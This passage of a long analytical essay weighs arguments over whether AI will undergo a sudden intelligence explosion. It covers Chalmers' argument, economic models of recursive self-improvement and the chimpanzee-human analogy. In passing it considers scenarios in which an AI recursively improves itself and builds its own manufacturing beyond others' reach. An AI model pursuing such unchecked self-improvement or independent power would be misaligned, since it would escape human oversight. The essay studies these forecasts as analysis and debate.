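4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each step assumes that no disaster, decision to stop, or other obstacle intervenes. Chalmers defended the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. He also argued that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to produce it too.

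The extension premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can develop further to get more intelligent results. In its report on a talk he gave, The New Atlantis notes that neither biological reproduction nor brain emulation counts as extendible. His emulation argument can therefore support the equivalence premise without supporting the extension premise.

The explosion comes from the amplification premise. This rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each AI can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. That would take three days at an hour per generation, or 73 years at a year per generation. In his argument, Chalmers took "before long" to mean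 within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion could be true without a hard takeoff.

A slight departure from proportionality is enough to stop the process. Suppose the first gain is 10% but each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before it: 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on. The AI then never gets beyond about 2.65 times its starting level, however many generations it goes through. Chalmers thought that doubting proportionality was the most promising way to resist his argument. In his 2012 reply to commentators, he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on it.

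David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with a single example, the difference between Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, and an average person, who designed nothing of importance. That example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains stay proportionate over many rounds. Thorstad also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. It isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, either, so the example doesn't even include a second round.

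### Thorstad's objections to fast growth

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He attacks the assumption that growth will stay fast while intelligence rises by orders of magnitude, which he calls an extraordinary claim that needs more support than a few suggestive considerations. World population also grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 paper projected that it would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed.

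Yudkowsky had answered this demand in his report eleven years earlier, arguing that someone who denies an explosion is also predicting a growth curve and has to defend it against the same evidence. The answer is fair, but it shows only that the question is open. Thorstad's standard is also a little higher than the practical worry requires. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI only needs to get far enough to build its own advanced manufacturing, and whether its growth stops soon afterwards makes little difference to everyone else.

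Thorstad's evidence is better on research itself, which he compares to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and Moore's law survived only because companies kept spending more. He argues that ideas run out because of the problem, not who works on it, so AI researchers will face the same decline. A defender can accept all of that and reply that the AI is also getting better at research, so the question is whether its ability rises faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

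He adds that computing power has grown exponentially without making computers exponentially more intelligent. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found exponential growth in computing power but only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. This is strong evidence against an intelligence explosion from faster chips alone. Yudkowsky expected most of the gains to come from better algorithms, and his comparison of Deep Blue with Deep Rybka supports that view.

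Thorstad invited defenders to produce a measure of performance that does grow exponentially. One candidate now is the length of the computer tasks that AI can complete. But companies increased their computing power exponentially over the same years, so this measure doesn't show that intelligence rises in proportion to anything an AI could quickly give itself.

Physical limits are less of a problem for the classic argument. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and Thorstad is surely right that growth must end somewhere. But we can't tell from these limits whether it ends near the human level or far above it, and Yudkowsky's scenario starts with software on existing machines.

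Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. As Yudkowsky would say, an intelligent agent will work on the slow part, but it will still have to wait for some experiments and chip deliveries. The disagreement about AI research has increasingly been about which parts stay slow.

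### The same question with λ and β

Economists approach the question with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a system of the same ability. Let E be research effort. Leaving out a constant,

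growth rate of A = E^λ · A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. It falls below 1 when researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar sceptical argument, that adding computing power and AI agents to a problem increases loss and repetition. The exponent β measures the effect illustrated by Thorstad's pond. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the progress that a given effort achieves.

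Once AI does the research, better software lets the same computers do more of it, so the model sets E proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β (r = λ/β > 1), and with constant exponents A reaches infinity at a finite date. This is the earlier equation dy/dt = y^p with p = 1 + λ − β.

Suppose that λ = 1 and the first doubling of A takes six months.

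| r | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 | 35 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12 | 148 months |

At r = 1.25, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into about 46 months. At r = 0.8, each takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so growth keeps slowing. The two cases look similar at first, since the first two doublings take about 11 months at r = 1.25 and 13 months at r = 0.8. People watching the start of an explosion might therefore not recognise it.

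Forty-six months is also far too long for a hard takeoff. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of six months, infinitely many doublings would take a year even if ideas never became harder to find. At r = 1.25, the first doubling would have to take about two weeks for the process to finish within four months. The case for a hard takeoff therefore requires both a value of r above 1 and a large jump in the speed of research when AI takes over.

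### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r from a period of steady progress. If A grows at a constant rate while effort (E) rises, the extra effort must be exactly offsetting the extra difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E.

Falling research productivity does not by itself rule out an explosion, as the chip figures that Thorstad uses show. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew at about 35% a year, compounded continuously. To make up for the fall in productivity, research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or about 7% a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of about 5, far above 1, even though chip research is a textbook case of ideas becoming harder to find. This doesn't mean that chip progress will explode, since each generation needs new factories and the size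 of atoms limits how small transistors can get.

Cunningham and colleagues put the figure at about 1 for AI software. They take effort to have tripled each year, citing estimates that staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Nobody can observe A directly, so researchers usually credit better algorithms with the rise in ability that extra computing power doesn't explain. One simple measure is the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut this by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

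Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary a lot. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025), and Ho alone (2026). Some figures cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and others cover the whole process of making a model. The last column below shows each growth rate divided by that of an effort that triples every year.

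| Estimate | What it covers | Growth of A per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho | Whole process | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the third row. Gundlach's lower figure would put r well below 1 and Ho's 2026 figure would put it well above 1, while the other two are closer to 1. The effort figure is also uncertain, because staff numbers include people who do no research. The data don't yet show whether the true value of r is above or below 1.

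An r below 1 would still allow a burst of progress. Suppose λ = 1, r = 0.7, software efficiency had been tripling each year, and full automation multiplies research effort by ten overnight. The first year after automation then brings about 3.7 years of progress at the old rate, and the second brings only about 1.3. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog essay, describes a more detailed model in which r is also 0.7 and the first year brings 3.5 years of progress. In either case, the first company to fully automate its research could gain several years on its rivals, even without an explosion.

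Tom Davidson's 2023 model combines this feedback with growing investment and produces a wide range of forecasts. According to a summary by a contributor to the discussion of *The AI explosion might never happen*, the model's median estimate is 2.9 years to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The classic arguments concern a later period, which begins roughly where this one ends.

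### Experiments and the supply of chips

So far, research effort in the model has meant only thinking. But AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and similar work, rather than for the final training of models. If AI suddenly supplies a thousand times as much thinking, the number of chips stays the same for a while.

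Suppose thinking accounts for a share s of research effort and computing for the rest, in the sense that doubling the thinking alone multiplies effort by 2^s. With a fixed stock of chips, growth then accelerates only if s·r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If s is a third, doubling the thinking raises effort by only 26%, and r would have to be above 3 for growth to accelerate.

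The two inputs may be easier or harder to substitute for each other than this. If AI researchers could choose their experiments much better, or learn more from small ones, they could get by with fewer chips. If every idea needs a test at full scale, extra thinking soon becomes almost worthless. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 from how companies responded to changes in the price of researchers relative to computing, but their results were inconclusive, partly because it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing or, more cheaply, asking managers what they would achieve with twice as much of either.

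Gundlach's results suggest a further problem, which is that most algorithmic improvements have helped large models more than small ones. Let A be the quality of the software and T the computing power used in training. The usual assumption is that ability depends on A × T, so better software can substitute for more computing power. An extreme alternative is that ability depends on min(A, T) × T, where min is the smaller of the two. With A = 100 and T = 10, the usual formula gives 1,000 and the alternative gives 100. If A then rises to 1,000, the first result rises to 10,000, but the second stays at 100 unless T rises too.

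The alternative would stop a software explosion almost at once. But the historical pattern has another explanation, which Cunningham and colleagues also discuss. Companies knew their computing power would keep growing, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale and little reason to look for ones that make the best use of a fixed supply. AI researchers who were short of chips might look for the second kind instead. Past data can't settle this, because the companies never had to work with a fixed supply.

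### The feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the whole loop was already strong enough to sustain acceleration without more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their data, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With r near 1, growth slows unless doubling efficiency also doubles research effort, which requires each point to raise research effort by about 15%.

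Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with what AI had done for research so far. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. The researchers consider this very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain would be only about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to multiply research effort about tenfold over the same 16 points. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration.

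This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, and effort still triples, then r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the generous 9%. If AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the gain is about 4% a point and the loop falls short of the threshold again. The result depends on the growth in software efficiency and the gain in researchers' productivity, and nobody has measured either well. The lower productivity figure seems more realistic, though, because researchers' own work is only part of what research requires.

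Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise, since recent models have helped research much more than early ones. In a note published by METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find none of the possible bottlenecks convincing enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters were more doubtful. In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the combined growth rate of computing power and software efficiency would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) gave an 8% chance.

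Even a loop that passed the threshold might not produce the kind of AI that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind. The loop depends on AI being good at improving algorithms, a task where a program can often check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues think that ability in mathematics, programming and similar fields could accelerate in this way while abilities that are harder to test lag behind. Such an explosion would be narrow unless the AI discovered a way of learning that worked just as well in other fields.

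## The argument from chimpanzees and humans

Nobody has seen an AI raise its own intelligence far beyond the human level, but natural selection has greatly raised the intelligence of one line of apes. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, and only the human line went on to build cities and reach the moon. Yudkowsky and others drew three arguments, which people often treat as one, from this history and from the place of humans among possible minds.

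The threshold argument is that a fairly small change in brain design brought an enormous change in power, so an AI might also leap ahead when it gains one last missing ability. The returns argument is that hominid brains (those of humans and their extinct relatives) kept improving for millions of years without each improvement taking far longer than the last, which suggests that minds don't rapidly get harder to improve. The scale argument is that all humans are close together on the scale of possible minds, so an AI climbing that scale would quickly go from the level of the dullest person to that of the cleverest.

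A threshold would make a takeoff sudden, and good returns would keep it going. A narrow range of human intelligence would leave people little time to react even if progress never jumped.

### The last gear

In *Hard Takeoff*, a December 2008 post, Yudkowsky wrote that the gap between chimpanzees and humans "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, like a machine that becomes far more powerful when somebody adds the last gear. He wrote "lightly" because the two lineages have been separate long enough for a good deal of complex adaptation, so the gap could be the sum of many improvements. As evidence for a threshold, he cited the similar overall anatomy of the two brains and the sudden appearance of sophisticated tools with the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, a few tens of thousands of years ago.

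The archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks had already challenged the evidence from tools in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000). They argued that fine blades, pigments and long-distance trade appeared in Africa at different times over more than 200,000 years. The change looks sudden in Europe largely because people arrived there with these skills.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons why progress might jump suddenly, of which the threshold was only one, and not all of them had to be true. In his exchange with Hanson, he remarked that relying on the threshold alone would give him a simpler story, closer to one that fits on a T-shirt.

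Scott Alexander describes a sharper version of the argument in the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. Similarly, an AI company might enlarge its models a hundredfold several times with modest results, then do it once more and produce a model that changes the world.

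Alexander also scales the human leap to the history of AI, a comparison he admits is very forced. If animal minds began evolving 500 million years ago, the seven million years since humans and chimpanzees split are 1.4% of that time. The same share of AI's history, counted from 1955, is about one year.

### Counting the neurons

Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that human brains are around four times the size of chimpanzees' brains. He has also said that the human prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important in planning, is about six times the size of the chimpanzee's. Both figures look somewhat high.

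The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues made neuron counts much more reliable by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting cell nuclei in samples. The table gives approximate figures from their work and from later counts.

| | Rhesus monkey | Chimpanzee | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 90 g | 390 g | 1,350 g |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 6.4 billion | 28 billion | 86 billion |
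| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 1.7 billion | 7.4 billion | 16 billion |

The chimpanzee figures are the least reliable. The whole-brain number is an estimate from brain size, and the cortical number comes from one hemisphere of one animal. If these figures are about right, the number of neurons increased more than fourfold from monkey to chimpanzee and about threefold from chimpanzee to human, or only about twofold in the cortex. This slightly supports the threshold argument, since the smaller increase had much larger consequences.

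The prefrontal figure depends on where anatomists draw the boundary. Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in 2016 that about 8% of human cortical neurons are prefrontal, the same share as in the other primates they examined, none of which were great apes. Chad Donahue and colleagues (2018) measured tissue rather than neurons, and found that the prefrontal share of the cortex was about 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. Since the human brain is about 3.5 times as heavy, the human prefrontal cortex would be roughly four times as large.

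Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. Yudkowsky thought size could not be the whole difference between humans and other animals, though this finding might suggest it. If enlarging an early hominid's brain fourfold were enough to make a human, he argued, humans would have evolved much sooner, because the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection. Evidence from whales supports his view, since long-finned pilot whales do not build things even though they have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, the main part of the cortex, more than twice the human number. The difference must include how the neurons work together, or what the animal can do with its body and its companions, and counting cells does not measure either.

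### Brains that grew as they improved

Yudkowsky put more weight on the returns argument. He observed that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", but round figures support it. *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, appeared about 4.2 million years ago, *Homo erectus* about 2 million and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000, so the two steps took roughly 2.2 and 1.7 million years. Typical brain volumes were very roughly 450, 900 and 1,350 cubic centimetres, so each step added a similar amount, although the first doubled the brain's volume and the second increased it by only half.

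Yudkowsky then inferred from the growth of hominid brains that better algorithms, meaning better ways for neurons to process information, had made additional brain tissue more valuable. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking is worth little, natural selection will favour a smaller brain, leaving the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on it than before.

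An improvement doesn't have to work this way. In Yudkowsky's counterexample, every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of labour, the first hot dog also takes one, and each later hot dog takes one more than the last. Nine meals then take 54 units, 45 for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns. Even if buns came to need no labour, 54 units wouldn't be enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55. One part that scales badly could limit a brain's growth in the same way. Since hominid brains did grow, Yudkowsky inferred that they were not limited like this.

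He drew the modest conclusion that large gains in intelligence don't always need exponentially more hardware, since brains did not grow a hundredfold between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. He thought this was consistent with an AI making large gains on existing computers. But because brain size and algorithms changed together, the record offers almost no evidence of what a larger brain would achieve with the same algorithms.

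He also could not say why brains stopped at their present size. Large heads make childbirth difficult, which might have set a limit, but some people have unusually large heads without harm to their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He accepted that the benefit of extra brain tissue for survival and reproduction may have levelled off recently. That would not prove that larger brains had stopped being cleverer, since clever people don't always have more descendants; von Neumann, for example, had one child.

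The argument has two further difficulties. First, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, selection for intelligence was probably growing stronger over the period. Steady gains under rising selection pressure are compatible with diminishing returns, just as steady gains in computer chips were compatible with falling research productivity. Second, growing cultural knowledge, as well as better algorithms, could have made larger brains more advantageous. As hominids accumulated knowledge about tools, plants and cooking, an individual with more capacity to learn had more to gain from it. Michael Muthukrishna, Joseph Henrich and colleagues set out a model of this kind in 2018. If their model is right, some of the gains that seem to come from better brains came from accumulated culture.

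The threshold and returns arguments also explain the same evidence in competing ways. If a final gear produced most of human power, the earlier improvements had comparatively little effect, and one lucky step doesn't show steady returns. The case for a final gear is weak if steady improvement produced most of that power. Someone who uses both arguments can therefore attribute only part of human power to each.

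### A gain that happens only once

The main objection to both arguments is that humans succeeded mostly because of language and culture, which our ancestors could acquire only once, so an AI that became a little cleverer than a person would not get the same benefit. Yudkowsky took this objection seriously enough to argue both sides of it over several rounds.

He first conceded that the moon landing isn't a fair comparison of one human brain with one chimpanzee brain, because there are far more humans and they can talk to one another. The more of humans' success we attribute to their numbers or to writing, the less we can attribute to better brains. But he argued that these causes are hard to separate, because humans needed both better brains and communication. Even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after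 a million years.

Speech and writing let thinking accumulate across populations and centuries. If that was a threshold and humans have already crossed it, nobody can cross it again. Yudkowsky replied that humans might be only 1% of the way across, since AIs could copy themselves and transfer complete skills to each other, like thousands of telepathic Einsteins.

He then gave a reason to doubt his answer. Going from no accumulation to 1% might matter far more than going from 1% to 99%. A thousand people who share a little might outdo a hundred million who share nothing, while a thousand who share perfectly could still lose to a hundred million who share a little. His counterexample was the printing press, which only improved on a kind of communication that people already had, yet its returns seem to have been well above those of speech or writing.

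Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, a chain of copies includes ten individuals on average before the skill is lost. At 95% it includes twenty, and at 99% a hundred. A small improvement in copying could therefore make culture much more useful abruptly. The gains continue beyond the human level because humans still make copying errors, but they become small once a skill lasts as long as anyone needs it.

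In a comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, one reader pointed out that some skills are easier to copy than others. Fishing might become teachable long before house-building, so culture as a whole could grow smoothly even if each skill arrives suddenly. Ngo accepted the point and called the copying argument inconclusive.

Yudkowsky considered generality as another possible one-time gain. Humans can grasp ideas that no chimpanzee can represent, such as the number thirty-seven. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so a superintelligence could not be more general. Yudkowsky found this less convincing than the argument from communication. He noted that many people never understand linear algebra, and argued that an immortal person with endless paper could carry out by hand a program that simulates von Neumann and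 still not understand it. He thought an AI that could build new ways of representing each problem would be far more general than we are.

He ended by accepting that hominids had crossed real thresholds, but he was "extremely skeptical" that all the big ones lay in the past. His skepticism is reasonable, and further thresholds may well exist, but we can't infer from this how large the next one is or whether the first capable AIs will reach it quickly. He conceded that records of growth can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain.

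### Explorers, islanders and children

Anthropologists have given the objection much more support than it had in 2008. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues that people survive mainly through knowledge that no individual could work out alone. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha, who lived there, ate fish and flour made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers ate nardoo too, but without the preparation that makes it safe, and Burke and Wills died. A third explorer, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

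Henrich had also proposed a model in which culture has a threshold. Each generation copies its most skilled member imperfectly. The average change in skill per generation is

−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where N is the number of people who learn from one another, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much the copies vary. Sometimes a learner does better than the model, and a larger group produces more of these lucky cases. If α is seven times β, skill rises in groups of more than about 620 people and decays in smaller ones. Henrich used this to explain why Tasmanians seem to have given up bone tools and fishing after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Other researchers dispute the archaeology and suggest that they simply had less use for these things.

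The formula fits one of Yudkowsky's rounds well. Crossing the threshold turns decay into growth, but doubling the group after that adds only 0.69β per generation. But software can be copied exactly, so α is zero and even a small group of AIs would be above the threshold.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees both succeeded on about 68% of trials with physical problems, such as tracking hidden objects and comparing quantities. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children scored about 74% and the chimpanzees about 36%.

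In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the last. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the final stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it, after thirty hours. The children taught and copied one another and shared the rewards.

These results suggest that a talent for learning from others came early and mattered a great deal, but they don't show that individual reasoning is the same in both species. Victoria Wobber and colleagues (2014) found that children and apes performed about equally on physical problems at age two, but by four the children were ahead and the apes had barely improved. By then the children had also had more language and teaching, so it is still hard to tell how much of their lead came from better reasoning. But comparing a chimpanzee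 with a modern engineer greatly overstates what better brains alone achieved.

If the cultural explanation is right, language models have had much of this inheritance from the start, because they learn from an enormous written record. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argues similarly against the idea that AI abilities will suddenly leap as human ones did. Evolution could pass on improvements only through genes, so most of what each animal learned died with it. Culture let humans keep that knowledge, which released a huge backlog of potential progress. AI developers already pass data, code and trained models from one generation to the next, so no comparable backlog exists. Pope's argument weakens the analogy considerably, but it does not rule out a leap with some other cause.

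### What natural selection was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the other influential objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. As Ngo quotes him, he argued that chimpanzee evolution selects for success at being a chimpanzee and "is not primarily selecting for making and using technology", or for science or the accumulation of culture. Simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at technology might therefore go unused for millions of years, because they bring an individual chimpanzee little benefit. Once such abilities become beneficial, they can improve very fast. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise much more smoothly.

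Alexander compares this to a company that designs excellent products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight, which is possible only because the company had neglected something obvious. AI Impacts adds that if someone had selected for human kinds of success all along, there could have been creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that resembled humans but were somewhat less capable.

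Yudkowsky replied, in a passage Alexander quotes, that chimpanzees are nearly useless for technology because their intelligence isn't general. No animal could evolve a separate ability for each problem in building a nuclear plant. Humans evolved to chip flint axes and outwit one another, and the same brains could also handle nuclear physics. He concluded that there must be designs in which a modest change opens up many fields at once. He granted that the path might look different when developers aim for generality, but saw no reason to assume it would be smooth.

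The reply establishes that such designs exist, but not that developers will come upon one abruptly, which is the point in dispute. Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison deserved little weight, and noted that Yudkowsky kept returning to it despite his own warnings against analogies.

Ngo was less sure that Christiano had won. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. For example, researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in 1969. One commenter multiplied the two figures and told Ngo that he should think Christiano 85% likely to be wrong. Others replied that the first figure could support either side, because if a simple change could transform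 chimpanzees, one might also transform an AI.

In the same discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that what developers select for matters, not how clever they are. He imagined studying physics for years and then learning abstract algebra very quickly. Anyone who measured only his algebra would see a sudden leap, but he had not been trying to learn algebra before. In his view, even clumsy developers should get fairly continuous gains in usefulness if they judge every system by its usefulness.

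Ngo's best answer is that training rewards something developers can measure, such as predicting the next word, even though they may want a useful system. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, acquired many of its skills as by-products of that task. Abilities that nobody directly selects for could still appear suddenly, as they did in human evolution.

Events since then favour Christiano on the main point. Companies have sold a long series of language models that were useful despite being far from matching a good human professional. In this respect they resemble the intermediate creatures that evolution never produced. A later model could still cross a threshold, but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is no longer good evidence that AI has to be nearly useless before then.

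### From the village idiot to Einstein

The scale argument depends on neither a threshold nor self-improvement. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that people think of the village idiot and Einstein as the two ends of the scale of intelligence. He thought they would be almost the same point on a scale that included mice, chimpanzees and every possible machine. An AI could therefore spend years advancing past mice and chimpanzees while everyone called it stupid, and then go from below the village idiot to above Einstein in about a month. He doubted that it would happen exactly this way, because he expected self-improvement to make progress uneven. Bostrom used the same scale in *Superintelligence*.

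In Alexander's numerical version of the argument, an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, and people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society, although it is still growing at the same rate. That last rise takes a year, which is too slow for a hard takeoff.

Human brains vary less than human achievements, so small differences between brains can accompany enormous differences in what people accomplish. Brain size correlates with measured IQ at about 0.3, which means size accounts for at most about 9% of the variation in IQ. Yudkowsky warned that childhood nutrition and parasites may explain part of that 9%. Von Neumann did not seem to need a brain even twice the normal size.

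Humans are close together on a scale of how minds are built, but they may be far apart on a scale of what minds can do. AI Impacts notes that differences within the human range seem to correspond to large differences in the ability to develop new theories of physics. The argument works only if AI progress is steady on the scale of how minds are built, and the way to check is to see how long AI has taken to pass from weak to strong human performance.

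### How long the crossing takes

Three cases show how much the answer varies.

| Task | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Mac Hack, a program from MIT, beats a person in a tournament game, 1967 | Deep Blue beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 1997 | 30 years |
| Go | Albert Zobrist's program can beat a complete beginner, late 1960s | AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beats Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players, 2016 | Nearly 50 years |
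| ARC-AGI-2 | Best AI score is 3%, May 2025 | Best AI score is above the human average of 60%, February 2026 | 9 months |

Chess is a clear counterexample to the scale argument in its simple form. Programs spent three decades inside the human range, and their makers could watch them pass one class of player after another. Go took even longer overall, but the final stage was quick. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol five months later. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and after 36 hours of training overtook the version that had beaten Lee.

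Those 36 hours cover only one training run, which followed half a century of research into how to write such a program. The run still shows that once a good method and enough computing power exist, a system can pass through the whole human range before anyone has time to study it at each level. For the same to happen with general intelligence, developers would have to find a method far better than those already in use.

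ARC-AGI-2 is closer to what the scale argument predicts. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The test's designers chose puzzles that people could solve and AI could not, so AI scores had to start near zero. Scores then rose above 60%, but that was the average test-taker's score, so the rise did not cross the whole human range. The companies also knew about the test and could train for this kind of puzzle. Still, AI went from almost complete failure to better than the average person in nine months, which leaves little time for anyone to adjust.

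The time is probably shorter because companies now spend far more on AI than chess programmers could, and because they improve general models that do better on many tests at once. But the three cases aren't a random sample, so we can't infer a trend from them. People also hear most about the tests that AI has recently passed, which makes crossings look faster than they are on average.

AI has also passed humans at different tasks at different times, so an arrow moving up a single scale is a poor picture of its progress. It passed the best humans at chess in 1997, when it could not reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, and at Go in 2016.

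The range that matters most for a takeoff is ability at AI research, from the weakest useful assistant to the best scientist. By Cunningham and colleagues' account, AI entered that range around February 2025, and it has not clearly reached the top. The crossing has therefore lasted more than a year and a half so far, which is far longer than Yudkowsky's month and far shorter than the thirty years chess took.

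## A few decisive insights or many small ones

A sudden takeoff could still follow slow progress through the human range, because AI might be missing one crucial idea. On this view, general intelligence rests on a few deep principles. A system missing one performs poorly however much its makers improve the rest, and its performance jumps when somebody finds the last one. Hanson thought that a capable mind needs thousands of small improvements and a great deal of stored knowledge, so no single discovery would make much difference.

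### What an insight does

In the exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His main example was calculus, which Newton applied to gravity but which also works on many other problems. A person who understands addition can add any two numbers, but Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolve arithmetic one case at a time. They first become able to add five to things, then to add six to odd numbers. Eventually these special cases cover almost everything they meet, and a creature with the general ability would have no advantage.

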